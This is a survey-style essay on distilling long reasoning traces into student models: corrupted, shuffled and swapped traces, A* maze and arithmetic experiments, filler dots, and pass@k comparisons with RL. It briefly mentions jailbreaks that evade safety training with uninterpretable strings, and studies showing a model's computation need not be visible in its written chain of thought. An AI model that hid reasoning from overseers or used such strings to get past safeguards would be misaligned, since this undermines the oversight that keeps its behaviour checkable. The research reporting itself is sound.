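| LiveCodeBench | 48.9% | 57.0% | 59.1% |

The most striking gain was on AIME, where the number of problems solved rose from 5 to 17 out of only 30. The other figures also rose.

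LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to a frozen model, worked about as well as full training while training less than 5% as many parameters. Li, Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the student learned patterns of reasoning rather than knowledge, since earlier work had found LoRA poor at teaching facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a reason to discount that argument. Even one bit per weight in their smallest model would come to about 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of their largest training set, so the number of weights that change is a loose guide to how much a model has learned.

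A better sign is that the student did not pick up its teacher's weakness at following instructions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that served as the second teacher, scored only 42.5% on a test of this. A student trained on 17,000 of its traces scored 75.8%, close to its 78.7% before that training. The student learned the teacher's way of working through problems and kept most of its own behaviour elsewhere.

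At several thousand tokens each, the 17,000 traces would contain roughly a hundred times as much text as Zhou and colleagues used. The student could therefore have learned more new material than the phrase "showing the student the form" suggests, so the main evidence for elicitation is what happened when the researchers damaged the traces.

### Damaging the content and damaging the order

For these tests Li, Cao and colleagues used 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. They first damaged the content, by choosing traces with wrong final answers, replacing digits with random ones, or removing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Then they damaged the order. Another model cut each trace into steps wherever the reasoning changed direction, and the researchers shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. In the tests of order, they left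 the tidy solution that follows each trace untouched. The average covers the four mathematics benchmarks in the table above:

| Training traces | Average | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
| Correct and intact | 66.3% | 89.2% | 58.5% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Reflection keywords removed | 63.0% | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 85.6% | 54.8% |
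| All digits randomised | 2.7% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 79.2% | 45.4% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% | 77.0% | 41.1% |

Li, Cao and colleagues report an average of 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores they list for it average 54.2%. With the corrected average, the result for shuffled steps changes from a small loss to a small gain.

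They conclude that structure matters and that content has minimal impact. The evidence supports the first claim well. Students trained on shuffled steps kept only 16% of the improvement, and on MATH500, the larger and steadier test, they did worse than with no training. The second claim is too strong. Wrong answers and missing keywords each reduced the improvement by about a quarter, and randomising 70% of the digits reduced it by about a third. However, these reductions are uncertain, since three AIME problems account for most of the drop with wrong answers.

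If each digit in the training examples has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random replacement is sometimes right, and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. SFT pushes the student towards this distribution, in which the correct digit is still by far the most likely. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so SFT pushes the student towards choosing digits at random. This probably explains why the score dropped sharply somewhere between 70% and 100% replacement. The result also fits the elicitation view, since only a student that can already do the arithmetic could tell which digits in the noisy traces were right.

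Training this student on ordinary short solutions from a public data set lowered its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4% and its AIME score from 16.7% to 13.3%. Ten short solutions had greatly improved the base model that Yang and colleagues used, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already wrote solutions of that kind. It lacked the habit of detecting a failed approach and trying another, and only the long traces contained examples of that.

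### Reflection with nothing to reflect on

Some of the students in these experiments are clear cases of surface imitation. A student trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted used reflection keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, slightly below the untrained model's. A student trained on fully shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would propose a different approach before trying a first one, or start with "Case 2" without having written a Case 1.

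A shuffled trace often starts in the middle of an argument, so a student trained on such traces that opens with "Wait" has copied its examples faithfully. No decision process determined the order of the steps, so the student had none to learn. We therefore can't infer that students trained on intact traces are doing the same thing more smoothly. The experiment shows that learning the vocabulary of reflection alone gives a student almost no benefit.

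The training data for the students trained without keywords never included the teacher writing "Wait", but it did include the teacher abandoning one line of work and starting another. These students kept 72% of the improvement.

Lippmann and Yang credit much of the gain from distillation to style, which seems at first to be the opposite finding. They sorted the turning points in about 17,000 R1 traces into four kinds: noticing an error, checking a result, exploring an alternative and pulling ideas together. About 96% of the successful traces contained at least three kinds. They then wrote all four into the template that GPT-4o followed to produce traces for the students.

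GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems with the template in its prompt. The 32-billion-parameter student also solved 5 before training, but solved 14 after training on GPT-4o's traces. The 8-billion-parameter student went from 3 to 10. That both students did so much better than their teacher is good evidence for elicitation, because GPT-4o could hardly have passed on a skill it lacked. But Lippmann and Yang gave GPT-4o up to five attempts at each training problem and kept only correct ones, so the evidence is less clean because the traces were better than GPT-4o's usual work.

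But along with the phrases, the template included instructions for GPT-4o to weigh alternatives, test intermediate results and go back when something did not fit. Lippmann and Yang count how often a trace backtracks as part of its style, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the word "Wait" from that of reconsidering. The keyword experiment can separate them, and its results suggest that reconsidering accounted for most of the effect.

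### Whether structure is still surface

A language model produces one token at a time and builds each step on the text already there, so the order of the text is also the order of the computation. For a reader, the order of steps is partly a matter of presentation, since a proof may state its conclusion first or last. Li, Cao and colleagues' description of the result as a matter of "structure, not content" can therefore make what the student learned sound shallower than it is.

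*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* uses this difference to defend against copying. GPT-4o rewrites a trace so that each intermediate conclusion comes before the reasoning that supports it. The rewritten trace keeps the information, and people can follow it, perhaps more easily than the original. But it loses most of its value as a training example, because a student model has to state each conclusion before working it out.

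Copying structure also requires judgement about the problem. A student can write "Let me check" anywhere, but it has to respond to the particular result it has just reached in order to write a check that tests that result, and to drop the result if the check fails. A layout template doesn't determine those choices. A student that makes them well has learned part of its teacher's policy, even if all the algebra inside the steps is its own.

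The elicitation view is therefore most convincing when stated more modestly than in its slogans. The student seems to already have the mathematical knowledge and to learn from the teacher how to search for solutions with it. Whether searching this way is an existing ability or a new one depends on how often the student did it before training.

### Habits that reinforcement learning can use

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied two small models that differed in just this respect. The models played Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of search. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both scored low at first, but after the same RL training Qwen scored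 about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. RL can strengthen only behavior that appears in successful attempts, so it can't reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that showed the habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and then ran the same RL as before. Llama matched or passed Qwen. It did just as well when every trace in the fine-tuning data ended in a wrong solution. When the traces were empty, or padded with meaningless tokens to the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, which rules out extra length as the explanation. After fine-tuning on all four habits, RL made Llama check and backtrack more, and set subgoals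 and work backwards less.

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found a similar result in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After RL on Countdown, the version first fine-tuned on the model's own correct attempts and the version first fine-tuned on its incorrect ones scored only three points apart. *SkillFactory* uses no teacher and instead rearranges the student's own samples into examples of checking and retrying to prepare it for RL.

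Imitation can teach a student a habit without teaching it when to use that habit, so the copied habit may be of little use until the student has been trained with RL. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared students trained on search traces, including dead ends, with students trained only on correct solutions, which could make several separate attempts within the same computing budget. Backtracking helped in Sudoku but hurt in Countdown, the game in which Gandhi and colleagues had found it valuable. After RL, the backtracking students improved substantially and found new search strategies, while the other students had mixed results.

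In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) later gave a model much less form to copy. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on eight three-line traces, each containing a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applied RL on GSM8K. The model solved 69.3% of problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 60.7% when it was fine-tuned on GSM8K's own correct solutions before RL, and 35.0% with RL alone.

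Misra and colleagues also corrupted the GSM8K solutions in 360 ways. Before RL, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with intact solutions to 13.8% with all of them corrupted. After RL, it was about 60% regardless of how corrupted the solutions had been, and accuracy before RL did not predict accuracy afterwards. They conclude that SFT supplies form and RL supplies function.

The advantage of false sums over correct solutions is probably smaller than it looks. Eight traces with *true* sums led to only 60.9%, and since false sums are unlikely to work better than true ones, an eight-point difference may be largely chance. But nearly all the other runs with three-line traces beat the full solutions, so the form seems to have been enough.

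This is harder to reconcile with Llama's failure after empty traces, since the false sums contained no checking or backtracking either. The difference between the tasks probably explains most of the discrepancy. A GSM8K problem can usually be solved in a few consecutive steps, and RL can find those steps once the model reliably writes something between the question and the answer. Countdown requires a search through many combinations, and a model that never backtracks may not discover that kind of search by chance.

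### How much ability there was to unlock

In one test, Li, Cao and colleagues directly measured what their students could do before training. They used *best-of-N sampling*, drawing 128 responses to each problem and selecting the best one with an oracle, a checker that has the right answer. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes 57% over eight attempts and 81% over sixteen.

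One response from a trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 responses from the same student before training. The untrained student evidently already wrote correct solutions fairly often, and training on the traces made it likely to write one on the first attempt. The untrained students' best-of-N scores were still rising at 128 responses, so they could sometimes solve problems that their trained versions usually missed.

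However, the oracle tells right answers from wrong ones, a difficult task that the trained student had to do for itself within a single response. If the student learned from the traces how to recognise a failing attempt, best-of-N sampling with an oracle cannot show whether the untrained model could already do this. Equal averages also do not show that the two methods solved the same problems.

The comparison does predict that a student that rarely reaches a right answer will gain little, because it has little ability for the copied form to bring out. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts and an oracle to pick the best answer. Training on the 17,000 traces improved it only marginally, whereas the other seven students that Li, Cao and colleagues tried improved noticeably. The ten examples used by Yang and colleagues had also done little for it.

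Yet the same Llama model learned a good deal from the far larger set of gpt-oss traces that Li, Xi and colleagues used. If 17,000 traces are enough for a student to learn the form of long reasoning, most of what the model learned from the larger set must have come from something other than form. DeepSeek-R1's traces had helped it much less, though they display at least as much reflection. The choice of teacher also mattered far more for this model than for the stronger ones.

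## The view that reasoning traces help without being understood

On the elicitation view, a student improves because its training traces show how a search for a solution goes, so the text's content and order should both matter. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts this. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), they accept that models answer more accurately when they write a trace first, but deny that the trace has to mean to the model what it means to a human reader.

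Their alternative is to regard a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, they suppose, there may be some extra text A such that

P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

Training on traces would then teach a model to write a suitable A for each task. The inequality can hold even if A is false or unreadable. Kambhampati and colleagues point to jailbreaks, in which attackers get past a model's safety training by adding strings of characters that no person could interpret. The inequality explains little, since it would hold just as well if A were a flawless proof. But it does show that a rise in accuracy is not, by itself, evidence that the content of the trace produced it.

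### A charge against readers

Hu and colleagues applied the phrase "cargo cult" to distilled student models. According to The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs of human-like reasoning*, Kambhampati's team instead applies it to people who see "aha" in a trace and infer that the model has had an insight.

Either charge could be true without the other. A student might have learned a sound procedure that its text describes badly, so that readers are misled even though the student has the skill. Kambhampati and colleagues support their charge with two studies of users. In one, students distilled on DeepSeek-R1's traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. In the other, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more willing to accept wrong answers. Both results are good reasons for readers to be careful, but they provide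 little evidence about what a student learns from a trace.

Kambhampati and colleagues write that traces can, but need not, have a meaning people can interpret, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence of the training data. This position is also milder than the one The Decoder attributes to the team, that traces lack any real semantic content. To establish the milder claim, the team needs only one clear case of a model that benefits from traces unrelated to its problem.

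### A search written out as text

Nobody can mechanically check the pages of English in R1's reasoning traces. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) therefore uses a task whose traces follow exact rules. The model has to find a path between two cells of a 30 by 30 grid that contains walls. The traces record the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. Each cell has a score f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves it would take to reach the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest f, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal.

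In the training text, "create 0 1 c1 c2" puts cell (0,1) on the open list with g = 1 and h = 2, and "close" moves a cell to the closed list. An invented example uses a 3 by 3 grid with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,1), and walls at (1,0), (0,2) and (1,2).

| Line of the trace | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c3 | (0,0) |
| close 0 0 c0 c3 | empty |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | (0,1) |
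| close 0 1 c1 c2 | empty |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | (1,1) |
| close 1 1 c2 c1 | empty |
| create 2 1 c3 c0 | (2,1) |
| close 2 1 c3 c0 | empty, goal reached |

The path is (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1). Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays a model's trace line by line and keeps the open and closed lists itself. If a model wrote "close 1 1 c2 c1" straight after the second line, the checker would reject the whole trace, even if the model went on to give the right path, because cell (1,1) isn't on the open list yet. It would also reject "create 1 0 c1 c2", because that cell is a wall, and any trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The errors that Valmeekam and colleagues list don't include closing a cell while another open cell has a lower f. The checker therefore seems to test the bookkeeping of A* more than its choice of which cell to explore next, which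 is the closest thing in the algorithm to a policy.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of a small Qwen model and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. The models started from random weights, so they had no pretrained abilities for the training to elicit. Some trained on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and others on 500,000 random cave-like grids. The training data contained either correct A* traces followed by solutions, or swapped traces, where each maze came with the complete trace for a different maze, followed by a correct path through the maze itself. For Wilson mazes, they also trained a model on solutions alone. Any legal path to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

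The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. Drunkard mazes, which a random walk carves out, have loops and open chambers. Depth-first mazes have long corridors.

| Trained on | Tested on | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Wilson | Drunkard | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
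| Caves | Caves | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Caves | Drunkard | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Caves | Wilson | Not reported | 40.8% | 45.8% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They are a nearly pure case of surface imitation, since they write fluent records of a search through a maze other than the one in the prompt. They find the path anyway, so a model can evidently copy the form of a trace without its procedure and still learn to solve mazes, presumably from the correct solutions that followed the traces. With different starting weights, the swapped-trace model still led by about 22 points on both caves and Drunkard mazes.

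Swapped traces oddly did better than correct ones, possibly because a model trained on correct traces learns to take its path from the trace, so a broken trace spoils the answer. Across all five maze types, 31% of the responses from the cave model with correct traces broke down first at a malformed line, compared with 4% for its swapped-trace counterpart. That 27-point difference is larger than the 17-point gap in their average accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and their data can't confirm it. If it is right, the correct-trace model did worse because it used its traces.

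Their experiment with mixtures suggests the same thing. Using a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, they swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. When every trace was swapped, it returned to at least the level for correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters and correctness does not. Consistency clearly matters, because a model can learn to rely on traces that are always relevant and to ignore ones that never are. But if models made no use of the relation between trace and maze, swapping a quarter of the traces should not have lowered accuracy.

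RL can further weaken the link between valid traces and correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct paths, not for valid traces. On caves, the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct paths with valid traces therefore fell from about 46% of all its responses to 39%, so all of the improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces. The most common first error after RL was closing a cell that was not on the open list. A model that leaves out some "create" lines would fail this check even if it were exploring sensible cells, so some of the drop in validity may only reflect abbreviated traces. The Wilson model's accuracy rose by ten points under RL, while its trace validity stayed at 97% to 98%.

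### How loosely validity and accuracy are connected

*Beyond Semantics* also reports a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces, which is hard to reconcile with its own numbers. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct paths came with a valid trace. Across all five maze types, the figure is about 96%, and the published totals imply that under 2% of the model's wrong paths came with a valid trace. The figure for wrong paths is low partly by definition, because the checker fails any trace that doesn't match the path. Still, knowing only whether this model's trace was valid would have been enough to predict whether its path was correct nearly every time.

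The connection weakens on longer problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on mazes whose traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on longer ones:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

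They conclude that the model has learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. Part of the fall in validity, though, comes from the strictness of the test, since one mistake anywhere makes a trace invalid. Each operation takes five tokens, so the longest traces contain 800 to 900 operations. A model that made one mistake per 1,200 operations would fail on about half of them. If the error rate per operation had stayed the same as on problems of the training length, validity in the longest group would have fallen to about 78%. It actually fell to 51.8%, which implies about three times as many errors per operation. The model did fail to generalise, but one would expect a model that had learned only the style to do much worse.

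### Problems that need their traces

The claim that meaning doesn't matter fares worse in two later tests from the same research group. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the Wilson experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times larger, with the A* steps written as English sentences. Trained on solutions alone, it solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes, so a trace had almost nothing to add there. On depth-first mazes it solved 78.2% after training on solutions alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones. They do again show a model solving mazes while writing invalid traces, but the benefit of swapped traces over no traces, which was the surprising part, has gone. (On Drunkard mazes both kinds of trace lowered the score, and swapped traces lowered it more.)

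In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, turned from mazes to school arithmetic. They used iGSM, which generates word problems in which some quantities depend on others. For example, the number of organs in a salt marsh depends on how many manatees live there. A program can determine which quantities each step should use and check every line. The models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, again started from random weights and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Besides swapping traces, the researchers took some traces and scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences together, leaving the remaining sentences intact.

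| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

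Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the models with swapped traces had learned almost nothing about problems of 20 operations or more. Their overall score of 81.7% comes from short problems, since they solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing a token. When a problem has more steps than that, the model has to write down a result and build on it, and a result from a different problem doesn't help.

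The scrambled traces are the better evidence for Kambhampati's position. Models trained on them never produced a trace that passed the checker, yet those trained with a tenth of the sentences scrambled did as well as models trained on correct traces, even on the longest problems. But the scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, and well-formed steps followed it. These models seem to need a trace that carries information about the specific problem, but not one that a person or a strict program would accept as a derivation.

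Even a model trained only on valid traces produced invalid ones more often as the number of operations rose. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. Over half of these invalid traces at 23 operations would have passed a check of only grammar and arithmetic, because the mistake was in which quantities a step used. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalisation, which is quite different from the original claim.

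Swapped traces may have helped so much in the mazes because they taught the model about grids in general. They contain thousands of correct examples of which cells are neighbours and how far apart two cells are. Qwen3-8B's 99.7% shows that a model can find these paths without a trace, although it may have seen mazes in pretraining. A model can also work through a maze as it writes the path cell by cell, which it can't do when the answer is a single number, as in an arithmetic problem. The small model's 10.0% after training on solutions alone may therefore reflect how hard the task is to learn from paths, more than any need for a trace when solving it.

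This also resolves most of the conflict with Li, Cao and colleagues, whose pretrained student lost most of its gain when they shuffled the steps in its training traces. Competition mathematics needs written working, and that student already solved many problems by producing it, so incoherent examples could damage a useful habit. The maze models had no such habit. Swapped maze traces also keep their steps in order and are always irrelevant, which makes them easy to ignore.

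One result from pretrained models does support the group's view. Kambhampati and colleagues describe question-answering experiments in which Llama and Qwen models did better after fine-tuning on right answers with wrong intermediate steps than on right answers with right steps. If the models could mostly answer such questions without intermediate steps, this result repeats the maze result.

### Dots in place of words

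A row of dots is the extreme case of a trace without meaning. If dots raise accuracy, a trace can help simply by giving the model more positions at which to compute. One team found in 2023 that replacing a commercial model's reasoning with dots gave no benefit, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel, and only after training that included suitable worked steps.

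More recent models can benefit from filler text without being trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and required an immediate answer. It got 54% right, but about 72% when they put a hundred or more dots or counting numbers between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on synthetic tasks and found gains of up to 13 points.

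Brauer and colleagues then converted the models' activations at each dot into the token they made most likely. For questions about the sum of two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. Copying the activations at the dots from one question into another made the model give the first question's answer outright 13% of the time, so the model uses what it computes at the dots but doesn't depend on it completely.

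This confirms that tokens can help a model without being meaningful to a reader, but it doesn't show that ordinary traces work like dots. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler could not match a written chain of thought. On one multiplication test, the gain remained even when they stopped the filler from drawing on the question, so some of the benefit doesn't come from working on the problem. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, Brauer and colleagues found that each intermediate value became readable inside the model just before the model wrote it, so at least on that task, the written values corresponded to the internal computation.

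### Which steps change the answer

A more direct test is to interfere with one step of a real trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence instead. They compared the final answers, counting only the reruns whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, shifted the answers more than calculations did. Critics suspect distilled students of copying such sentences for show, but in this student they affected the answers. The sample was only 20 traces on ten problems, chosen because the model solved them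 between 25% and 75% of the time.

Bogdan's method shows that a sentence matters, but not that its stated content does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested content by predicting how changing a step would change the answer. Their models followed chains of invented facts about how made-up names were related, stating each link along the way. They left the text alone and replaced the activations at one stated link with those from a run in which that link was different. Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random position. This was nearly as often as when they changed the underlying fact in the prompt (83%). The smaller Qwen3-1.7B switched in 54.8% of cases, and its rate fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six. The task makes an effect of stated content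 easier to find because it forces the model to state its links.

How much a step matters also depends on whether the model needs it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The corruptions differed between tests, but when Jia and Mu changed numbers in both GSM8K and the multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the error rate on the multi-step arithmetic was about 16 times as high. A model that recovers from a bad step may still have used the original one, because it can work from the question and the earlier steps instead. With that caveat, the pattern matches the arithmetic experiments, in which traces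 from the wrong problem did little harm until the sums became long.

A lot of the text in long traces does appear to have no effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

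Readers also can't easily tell which steps affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two self-checks in one solution to a geometry problem. The first, which raised a possible error in the setup, had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, which raised a possible error in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and increased that chance from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked capable language models to find the influential steps from the text, the models did better than chance but fell far short of the best score possible given the measurements. Training a model specifically to find these steps helped considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

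## The view that imitation can pass on the skill itself

Some researchers think that distillation on long traces from a strong reasoner can give a student abilities it did not get from pretraining. Most of their evidence compares a distilled student with the same model without a teacher, either trained on its own or allowed many attempts.

### Learning from R1 or from practice

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers of that model describe fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, without any RL. Gudibande and colleagues had about a tenth as many examples for broad imitation. The developers then checked whether a smaller model could do as well by practising alone. They put the base model Qwen2.5-32B through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science problems, and compared it with the R1 student of the same size:

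| Benchmark | RL alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

On AIME, the distilled student closed 78% of the gap between the RL-trained model and R1. On GPQA it closed 43%, perhaps because science questions depend more on facts that the traces did not contain.

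The developers also had each model attempt every AIME problem 64 times and submit its most common answer. The distilled student scored 83.3% and the RL-trained model 60.0%, less than the distilled student scored in a single attempt. Voting cancels out occasional slips, but the RL-trained model's most common answer was still wrong on 12 of the 30 problems, so such slips were not its main weakness.

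For a model of this size, training on a teacher's text can work better than a long course of RL. R1 was a 671-billion-parameter model trained with RL, so the student benefited from a much larger training run. The developers don't rule out that a small model could reach the same level without a teacher, but they expect it to need enormous computing power. Their comparison also omits the base model before either kind of training, which may already have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally.

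### What a model can solve in many attempts

The usual measure of what a model can do now and then is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. It is best-of-N sampling with an oracle under another name. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers usually draw a larger number n of responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

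pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 40 responses are correct, pass@8 is 36%.

If training only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find, the trained model will lead at k = 1, but the base model should catch up as k grows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

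The base models' rare successes were mostly real. The researchers read responses to 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely got right, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They conclude that current RL methods make a model more efficient at reaching solutions it could already find, but narrow the range of problems it can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this conclusion.

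Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter R1 student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. The student's pass@k was clearly higher at every k they plotted, and they infer that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1. This is the most direct evidence for the optimistic view, but it comes from one student, and they show the gap in a graph without stating its size. The base model also had no examples in its prompt and often produced badly formatted answers. This matters less as the number of attempts grows, but it may account for some of the gap.

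### Flexible reasoning from 920 traces

A much smaller set of traces can also beat RL. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. (They are a different team from Hu, Peng and colleagues, who called distilled students a cargo cult.) They kept the wrong answers, about 15% of the total, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the whole set. They then compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same base by RL alone. HMMT is a high-school competition whose 2025 problems are harder than AIME's:

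| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 16.8% | 46.9% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3% | 48.7% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9% | 65.9% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 71.3% | 13.8% | 28.3% |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 82.7% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

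The distilled student solved more HMMT problems in one attempt than the base model did in eight. But eight attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve the problems it missed. DAPO also has a large lead over its base model at pass@8, and when Yue and colleagues gave both models many more attempts, the base model eventually overtook DAPO.

Hu, Lu and colleagues attribute the student's success to *flexible reasoning*, which they define as the frequent use of two behaviours. One is looking at a problem from several angles or trying different approaches. The other is *metacognitive awareness*, which means monitoring one's own progress, including hesitating, checking and backtracking. The researchers had GPT-4o mark and count the passages in each response that showed each behaviour. On AIME 2024, the distilled student averaged about eight instances of each per response, far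 more than the base model or the RL-trained ones. Models with higher counts also tended to score higher.

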